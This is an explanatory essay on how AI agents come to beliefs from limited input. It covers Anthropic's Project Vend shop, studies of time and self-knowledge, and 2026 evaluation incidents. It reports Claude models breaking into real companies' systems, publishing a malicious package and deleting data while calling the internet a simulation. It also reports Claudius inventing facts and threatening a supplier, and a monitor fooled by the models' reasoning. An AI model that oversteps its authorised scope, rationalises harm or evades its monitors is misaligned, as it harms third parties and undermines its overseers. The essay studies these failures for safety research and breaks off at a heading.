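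*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that an AI has to take a person's concepts into account before it can learn that person's values. In the paper's example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks of every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

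One experiment tested this in a simple grid world. In the hard case, the simulated walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three demonstrations, because the other two required a shortcut that it did not recognise. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences got them wrong with high confidence, while one that also inferred how the walker understood the grid got them right. On average, most of the 100 people who tried the same task also got them right.

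The observer's estimate is wrong here, and Alice's preferences never change. People who watch an AI system could make the same mistake. A robot that squeezes a patient's arm too hard may be indifferent to the patient's pain, or it may have no concept that separates this grip from a safe one.

The closest measurement of a link between concepts and behaviour comes from Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their simple learning agents chose among short descriptions of actions and received rewards based on people's moral ratings, from 0 to 100. Each agent had a fixed table of how similar the actions were, taken from a language model, and used it to guess the ratings of actions it had not tried. In simplified form, the guess for a new action $x$ is an average of the known ratings $y_i$, weighted by similarity $k$:

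$$\hat y(x) = \frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}.$$

Suppose the agent knows that "steal candy" has a rating of 10 and "share candy" a rating of 90, and is considering "steal a wallet". If the new action's similarities to the two are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent guesses a rating of 18 and will probably avoid the action. If the table lists the action as equally dissimilar to both, the agent guesses 50 and may well try it to learn its actual rating.

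Wynn and colleagues used 50 actions, 25 for learning and 25 for testing. Agents whose similarity tables more closely matched people's judgements earned higher moral ratings and took fewer immoral actions in both phases. The pattern held for most of ten values, including honesty and fairness. When the researchers rewarded description length instead, human-like similarities no longer worked best, so the advantage is specific to learning what people care about.

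This shows that concepts can affect how quickly and safely an agent learns a goal from correct rewards, but not that a language model with unusual concepts of warmth or pain has different goals. The agents were small statistical programs, the researchers supplied the similarities and the reward, and none of the comparisons isolated sensory concepts.

A more direct test could build on the retraining by Wu and colleagues, who compared ratings but not choices. Researchers could retrain one copy of a model until its ratings for touch and bodily sensation match people's, train another copy on an equal number of unrelated ratings, and give both copies the same choices about actions that might hurt someone. If the copies understood the consequences equally well but still chose differently, the change in concepts would be a plausible cause. If they chose alike, the difference in ratings would matter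 less for goals than it appears to.

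## A shop run through messages: place, time and source

In 2025 a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, relying on messages to learn what was happening there. Anthropic set up the experiment, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, and described the first phase that June.

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers checked themselves out. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers, almost all of whom worked at Anthropic. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

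### What reached the shopkeeper

| Channel | What arrived | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, a workplace chat program | Customers' requests, complaints and news of delays | Whether the messages were true, and that this was Slack at all, since Claudius had instructions saying it used email |
| Email | Replies from wholesalers and from the people who restocked the shop | That Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler, and that the tool could not send real emails |
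| Web search | Products, suppliers and prices | Anything about this particular shop |
| Notes | Balances, cash-flow forecasts and whatever else Claudius had written down | Earlier events it had not written down |

The tools Anthropic lists for Claudius don't include a camera or shelf sensor. If someone took a drink without paying, Claudius could find out only from a message or from figures that didn't add up.

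Claudius needed the notes because the full history of the shop was too long for its context. The notes worked as a belief state written in prose, and any mistake in them carried over to later decisions. If Claudius made a promise and didn't note it, it had no access to that promise a week later, just as it couldn't see inside the fridge.

### The account, the cubes and the blazer

Claudius lost money. Anthropic attributes much of the loss to a lack of careful prompts and good business tools, and suspects that training as a helpful assistant also made the model too willing to grant requests. The shop's main failures vary in how much they reflect missing information or eagerness to please.

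Customers paid through the payment app Venmo, and for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up. If the real account name had dropped out of its context, that would explain why Claudius didn't know the name, but not why it invented one instead of asking. The goal of giving customers a usable answer may have contributed, but a full explanation also has to include the tendency of language models to fill gaps with something plausible. Once the invented name was in the conversation, later replies could treat it as established, much as the model that guessed "Maxwell" went on to write as if Maxwell were the author.

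Claudius's eagerness to please explains its sales at a loss better than any limit on what it could perceive. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It had a search tool, so it lacked the costs mainly because it didn't look them up. It also gave out discount codes when customers pressed for them, and gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

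One employee questioned Claudius's 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, given that staff made up 99 percent of its customers. Such a discount wipes out the profit on anything marked up by less than a third. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Here it had the relevant fact and had stated the right conclusion. Pressure from customers could explain why it resumed the discounts, but so could forgetting, since Anthropic says memory was a substantial problem in this phase.

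Some of Claudius's bad decisions don't look like attempts to please anyone. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A shopkeeper that just wanted to say yes would have ordered it. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer told it that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. It couldn't see the fridge, but it had the information it needed from the customer's message.

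On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

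It stopped after noticing that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting, which also never took place, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

Missing input can explain part of this. Nothing in a stream of office messages shows whether the one answering them has a body, and a human shopkeeper's messages would look much the same. But employees told Claudius outright that it was a language model, and this didn't settle the matter. Eagerness to please might account for the offer to deliver in person, though hardly for the threat to Andon Labs. It seems more likely that Claudius kept building on its own earlier text, since an invented conversation preceded the confusion and an invented meeting ended it. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode. It does mention that Claudius had discovered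 some ways in which the set-up was deceptive, such as the use of Slack in place of email. (In 2026, other Claude models made the opposite kind of mistake about their surroundings and took the real internet for a simulation.)

### What better tools changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Several of the new tools supplied information that Claudius had lacked or failed to look up:

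- Customer-management software kept track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries.
- The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
- A web browser let it check prices and delivery details on suppliers' sites.
- Payment links let it collect money before it ordered anything.
- Reminders let it schedule messages to itself.

Anthropic also began requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a request for it. Its prices went up and its waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes. By the end of the phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to New York and London.

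To pressure Claudius to perform, Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash arrived, and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved roughly eight in nine. Anthropic says the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so a second opinion from Cash added little.

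The improvement suggests that missing information had caused a good part of the losses. It is weak evidence about any single tool, because the models, prompts and tools all changed, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. The agents were still eager to please after they got the new tools. Anthropic describes them as deciding from the perspective of "a friend who just wants to be nice", and staff who tried to trick Claudius still often could.

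More information also didn't help when Claudius never questioned a plan. An employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Neither agent objected until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Both had web search, and the models may well have learned about the law in training, but nothing in the conversation prompted them to check.

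### How old is the last answer?

A language model receives nothing between messages, so it can't tell a pause of ten seconds from one of ten days unless the text mentions the time. The reminders in the second phase of Project Vend partly make up for this by marking the passage of time with a message.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models can tell when an earlier result is out of date. An agent that has looked up the radius of the Earth never needs to look it up again. If it has looked up a share price and the user asks for it again, the old figure will probably do after five seconds, but after an hour the agent should check again.

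Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 kinds of situation, from archives that rarely change to stock markets that change within seconds. Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges were confident.

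A model's score is the average of two rates:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{calls made when people wanted one}}{\text{cases where people wanted one}} + \frac{\text{calls avoided when people wanted none}}{\text{cases where people wanted none}}\right).$$

A model that always calls the tool gets 100 percent on the first rate and 0 percent on the second, for a score of 50 percent, the same as guessing. A model that calls it in 40 percent of the cases where people wanted a call and avoids it in 80 percent of the others scores 60 percent.

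Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55 percent, mostly because the input lacked the information needed. The three versions of a conversation are then identical, so a model can go only by the subject, for instance by rechecking share prices but not the Earth's radius.

Cheng and colleagues then put the time at the start of every message, but no model scored above 65 percent. Stating the length of the last gap between messages brought little further improvement. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was needed. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure of time even when they had timestamps.

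Letting models reason before they acted barely helped. They mostly ignored the timestamps they were given. The reasoning of six Qwen3 models included an actual timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases, and words such as "time" or "hour" in at most 16 percent. In about a quarter of cases, one small model also reasoned that no call was needed and then made one anyway.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Further training on people's preferences produced large gains in every model the researchers trained, though none had more than 8 billion weights.

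TicToc's scores may already be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited tests of language models on 20 newer models. Of the original effects, 44 percent had largely disappeared and another 34 percent had weakened significantly. Many of the effects that disappeared were failures of capability, and TicToc measures a similar kind of failure.

Later work also found that training helps models use the time. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, gave a small Qwen model tasks such as deciding whether stored data had expired or a background job had finished. The prompt described the situation, but the elapsed time $\tau$ reached the model outside the text. The researchers turned $\tau$ into 31 numbers and used them to scale and shift the model's internal activations $h$:

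$$h' = h + \alpha \odot \big(\gamma(\tau) \odot h + \beta(\tau)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the scaling and the shift, $\alpha$ sets how strongly they apply, and $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. Training adjusted all three and a small add-on to the model, but did not change the original weights.

The trained model chose the right action in 93 percent of cases, but only 55 percent when the researchers withheld the time. When they supplied times from other examples, accuracy fell to 33 percent, largely because the model acted on the wrong time. This is good evidence that it was using the time it was given. A version trained with an ordinary timestamp in the prompt reached 99 percent. The model with the separate time signal got only 51 percent right on a kind of task missing from its training, which involved usage limits that reset after a while.

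These scores aren't comparable with TicToc's, because here fixed rules determined the right answer and the model chose from a set list of actions. Siavoshian and colleagues also note that ordinary code handles a simple expiry date more reliably than any language model. They think the separate signal is useful when the text can't be trusted, since a user can write a false time into a conversation but can't change a number supplied outside it.

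### Which model is this?

A language model has to get facts about itself from its training or its context, because it can't look in a mirror as a person can. The facts in its training are mostly about older models, since people write about a model after its release.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were. The test left out the system prompt, the developer's opening instructions, which state the model's name in the companies' own chat products. The models correctly named their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or size class. Some models get even the family wrong. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 have called themselves ChatGPT and Claude, respectively.

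One sentence in the prompt can tell a model its name, but correcting its estimate of what it can do is harder. Variengien asked models to place themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models rated themselves too low, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gave itself about the same score as the much smaller Haiku 5.5.

The models then had free access to the web and could write code to test their own abilities, but they made little use of these ways to get the missing evidence and barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from the models working out how recent their knowledge was and concluding that they must have been released after that date. Variengien calls these quick experimental results, and suggests that what models believe about themselves may depend more on what they have read about earlier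 models than on anything they have done. This would fit how training works, since solving a hard problem in training changes a model's weights but leaves it no record of having solved it.

Models can be wrong even about which facts they know. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested them on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and central-bank decisions. On the facts used for the comparison, GPT-5 answered 76 percent correctly but claimed to know only 38 percent. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61 percent right, compared with about 27 percent expected from guessing. When told to answer as of an earlier date, models stopped claiming to know most of the facts they had claimed to know before, but their accuracy didn't change. An analyst who tells a model to forecast 2019 without hindsight may therefore get a forecast that uses hindsight, even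 if the model says it is guessing.

A model might in principle learn about itself by examining its own internal activity. Researchers have tested this by inserting the pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of such experiments and reruns many of them. It calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other explanations account for much of the apparent success.

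This kind of ignorance matters when an instruction refers to the model itself. A developer might tell an agent to hand a job over to a person whenever the job is beyond the agent's abilities. If a strong model and a weak one rate themselves about equally, they may hand over at about the same point, even if both are trying to follow the instruction. That point will be too early for the strong model or too late for the weak one.

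### Who is speaking

The cleaning robot did not get its goal through its camera. A language-model agent usually gets its current task as text, through the same input as everything else. In the shop, each output depended on the model's weights and on a single stretch of text:

$$h = (\text{owner's instructions},\ \text{customers' messages},\ \text{tool outputs},\ \text{notes}).$$

Suppose this text contains the sentence "Sell the cubes for $10." From the owner it is an order, from a customer it is an opening bid, and on a competitor's website it is a fact about the market. The agent needs to know where the sentence came from to know how to respond. If it gets the source wrong, it may adopt a new goal, whereas a robot that misreads its camera only forms a false belief.

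Developers label each part of the input with its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking partly from how the text sounds, so a label helps a model identify the source but doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

Claudius had trouble judging its sources in both phases. Before Cash became chief executive, the staff voted on a name for the new executive, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted for this name. Claudius accepted the claim without evidence, although it could have asked the supposed voters. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

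Some of the eagerness to please may come from the same difficulty. In an ordinary chat, the model is usually supposed to help the person writing. A customer who asks Claudius for a discount writes in the same way, but the request conflicts with the owner's instruction to make a profit. A model trained mostly on ordinary chats could easily treat the customer's wish as its task. If so, a better inventory system would reduce the losses without removing their cause, which is roughly what happened in the second phase.

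Goals can also come from other agents. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Levine notes that this goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) supports that account of how the attack spread.

Designers can prevent some decisions from being made through messages. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, even in the second phase. A person therefore had to approve each purchase, including any gold bars a customer had persuaded Claudius to try to buy.

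## The internet taken for a simulation

Claudius had to run its shop using messages that left out most of what happened there. In 2026, four other Claude models broke into computers despite receiving a great deal of evidence that the computers belonged to real companies.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill. The model gets a made-up scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic runs such tests before it releases a model, without the safeguards that block hacking in its products. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew that a configuration error had left the models with internet access. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

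Anthropic found three of the incidents in July 2026, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth from January 2026. It also reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

### What the four models did

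| Model | How the exercise went wrong | What the model said about the systems it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet early on | They were part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used a password or key leaked by one of the systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
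| An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | They were part of a sealed replica of the internet | Broke into an outside company's system, then recognised the company as real and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag on its assigned target | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account at a company whose name nearly matched the fictional one |
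| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | They were machines set up for the exercise | Entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information |

PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In every case the model was still trying to solve its exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything or to work with other agents.

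### Two readings of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and it concluded that they thought what they found was part of the exercise. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism is only weak evidence that it is real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported that Mythos 5 believed its package was part of a simulation.

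Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that issued the websites' security certificates and because the computers gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was right. The model probably expected an earlier year because its training data ended earlier, so its stored knowledge misled it much as the faulty map misled the delivery drone. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

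A small belief-state calculation shows what the idea of a simulation can do to evidence. Each new sign $e_i$ should multiply the odds that the internet is real:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid \text{real})}{P(e_i\mid \text{simulated})}.$$

Suppose the prompt leaves a model 95 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and it then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real go from 1:19 to 1,024:19, a probability of about 98 percent. But if the model decides that a good simulation would show every one of these signs, the odds don't change, and it stays 95 percent sure however many it sees. Everitt and Hutter's agent had the same problem with the theory that its true goal was "whatever the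 sensor reads", which no reading could contradict. A model should give an explanation that fits any evidence a lower probability from the start. In this case, people are unlikely to build a replica of the whole internet, including payment companies and strangers' servers, for one exercise.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and a reckless one is willing to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The July report had already said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed, so Anthropic has mostly changed how much of the blame it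 places on the model.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more of the blame on the set-up, calling the incidents a problem in the supply chain for evaluations because one partner had built all four exercises. This explains fairly well how the models got out, and closing the network would have prevented the harm, but it doesn't explain as well why a model carried on once it was out. A separate incident suggests that models can act this way without a false prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, although the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

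METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. It had published no findings on them by early December 2026, although a team led by Greenblatt had reported on the OpenAI incident in August. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's August report. The experiments below are Anthropic's tests of its own models, and they rely heavily on language models to classify the answers. Anthropic could not check every classification by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects these less.

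### What Mythos 5 could have worked out

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly labelled the outputs as real in only three places, about 1 percent of the time. It described them as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time and ignored the question the other 27 percent.

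The gap between 79 and 1 overstates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was working on something else. The copies also hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which a careful reader would give some weight. But the result shows that the signs were there and that the model could read them.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the plan, at about the 70th of its 1,881 actions, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. That fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400.

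The transcript was too long for the model's context, so its earlier part was compressed twice. Acknowledgements fell to nearly zero after the first compression and rose to about 40 percent after the second. Compression may have kept a conclusion but dropped the doubts about it, as Claudius's notes could preserve a mistake, though that would explain only the fall.

Answers to such questions are weak evidence of what a model believes, because they depend on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time in one version of the test, and 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. It also contradicted itself. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, which is a good reason to stop when the risk is attacking strangers. But when asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge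 and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent at most. When it had admitted some risk and then had to explain why it was continuing, it went back to being certain that the target was not real in 56 percent of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in 7 percent.

### Adding signs of reality

To find out what was driving the actions, Anthropic edited the transcript and let the model continue from there many times. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers changed a tool output to include clearer signs of the real internet. The rate at which Mythos 5 stated that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, as it did with the original output and with signs of a simulation. Adding evidence earlier in the run also made no significant difference to its actions. In one continuation, the model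 wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

This result is the strongest evidence against the July reading. If the model had attacked because it thought the target was fake, making it say that the target might be real should have made it more careful.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a present-day AI that talks to people does not control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to a German ambassador who, apparently in good faith, assured the Soviets of his country's good intentions in 1941 while his government prepared to invade. He was writing about the OpenAI incident, but his argument would explain why Mythos 5's statements could change so much while its actions stayed the same.

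The separation can't be complete, because a stronger statement changed what Mythos 5 did. In one line added to the tool output, Anthropic told the model outright that the host was live on the public internet and not a copy built for the exercise. The model then never carried out its original plan. In 22 percent of continuations, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

So Mythos 5 did not treat real and simulated targets alike. It held back when the evidence was unambiguous, but carried on when the evidence was strong and still allowed another explanation. The explicit line could also have worked partly as a hint that somebody cares whether the target is real.

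Reminders of the rules worked in much the same way, but wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task. When this message was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time. The rate fell to 55 percent when one of the model's own turns followed the message, and to 40 percent when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The message was still in the context each time, so the model had not lost the information. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the research model and Opus 4.7.

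Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these experiments: another Claude model made up the tool outputs in the longer continuations, and the edits may not look natural. The model being tested was also continuing a transcript in which it had already behaved badly, which could by itself make further bad behaviour more likely.

### Signs inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 did not write down. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19 percent), the tool's text indicated that the environment was real, although nothing the model had written nearby suggested this. A second tool compares the model's internal activity with the activity that usually comes before a given word. It detected words of uncertainty, such as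 "probably", at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences about the simulation and at 8.2 percent in similar text.

These figures are weak evidence of hidden doubts, because the autoencoder's descriptions can be made up and a difference of 3.4 percentage points is small. When the model wrote in follow-up answers that everything was harmless, the autoencoder sometimes described it as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing such a justification, so the autoencoder may only have been describing the text. Of the four methods, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience with them, even though both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately.

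### A model that investigated and a model that never asked

When the research model lost its target, it used about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. The certificates were genuine, but some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model labelled 31 percent of the evidence as real, 38 percent as simulated and most of the rest as unclear. A separate copy that saw the same items one at a time labelled 66 percent as real. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

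It did stop when it recognised the name of a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. The replays make it look more like luck. From the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were a fresh 5.5 percent chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time, since

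$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

If each decision depends on the earlier ones, so that a model that has carried on once will carry on again, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know whether the decisions are closer to dependent or independent.

The research model backed off every time the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. This is further evidence that a model's reasoning can guide its actions, at least when the reasoning reaches a definite conclusion. The research model was also more candid about its mistakes than Mythos 5. When asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly admitted this in every answer.

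Opus 4.7 usually recognised that it was attacking a real company and not a simulation. When asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 percent of the time. But it also said 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to enter the system, mostly because the company had the right name and it could reach the site from the exercise. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that it had none. It could have asked itself this at any point, but it considered ownership or permission in only 1.5 percent of replays.

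More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7. It took some action against the site in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, and in 67 percent after it saw a registration record for a business several years old. A banner on the site that prohibited access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 didn't know whether it had permission, and it responded when someone told it. Mythos 5 had already worked out that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, and more evidence about the internet did not stop it.

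The early version of Opus 4.6 has had only a preliminary assessment. Anthropic is less worried about it because it tried to give up eight times. Its reasoning included no descriptions of the environment as simulated and no questions about permission.

### How the task could shape the reading

In the vault and terminal log examples, someone lacked a fact because it had no way to reach them. Here the models received the evidence, and they could interpret it when they saw it on its own. Something about the run, most likely the task, made them interpret it differently.

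The best support comes from an experiment in which Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to say that, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could end the exercise without penalty by giving a valid reason. From the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. From the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 percent of the time. The evidence about the internet had not changed, but finishing no longer depended on the internet being a simulation.

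In another replay, the research model saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It interpreted this evidence correctly and left those systems alone, but then always searched for other targets that might be simulated. A model that searches through enough real systems this way is likely to mistake one for a legitimate target.

Some of the bias may come simply from language models' tendency to continue in the direction of their earlier text, as Claudius did. Mythos 5's fading acknowledgements and the fading effect of the scope reminder would both fit this explanation, whether or not the model also had a strong drive to capture the flag. The way out suggests that the drive mattered too. Neither experiment cleanly separates the two causes, because every transcript contained both an unfinished task and a long record of working on it.

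Training may also have taught models to assume they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses "simulation" whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on these grounds. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. The habit did no harm until the internet was real, much as running to the right worked for the CoinRun agent until the coin moved. But such justifications became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them consistently, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

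Anthropic now regrets one decision, about which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two, one of them on tasks where a legitimate obstacle blocked the way and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the checkpoint.

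### Newer models in a simulated exercise

Anthropic tested whether its later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, would do the same. It first had them continue the old transcripts from just before the harm. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back on the next turn about 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back when it continued the research model's transcript. A single turn added to another model's work is a poor guide to what a model would do on its own, so Anthropic also built new exercises.

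In the first exercise, models could get the flag only by going outside the stated scope, onto a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious package, in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The second exercise gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox (the closed-off environment they work in). Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models here, but the older Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures, at 70 percent.

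Every model that did severe harm in the first exercise had stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

The models in these exercises were right that they were in a simulation. The simulated people's messages came from a language model and may have sounded like it. This makes the 31 and 33 percent hard to interpret. In some of those runs, the model may have correctly recognised the simulation and known it could do no harm, while in others it may have been ready to dismiss the real internet as a simulation too. The exercises also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The difference between Mythos 5 and its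 successors is better evidence because all of them faced the same auditor, though that difference might also shrink in a more convincing simulation.

### A monitor that read the reasoning

Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitoring system, based on a language model, that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

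More information made this evaluator worse, as it did for the judges in Zhou's experiment, who did better when they had not seen the proposed answer. But removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm, and it flagged nothing when given only the actions. Monitoring each transcript both with and without the reasoning would have caught both models, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

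### Telling a model that it is being tested

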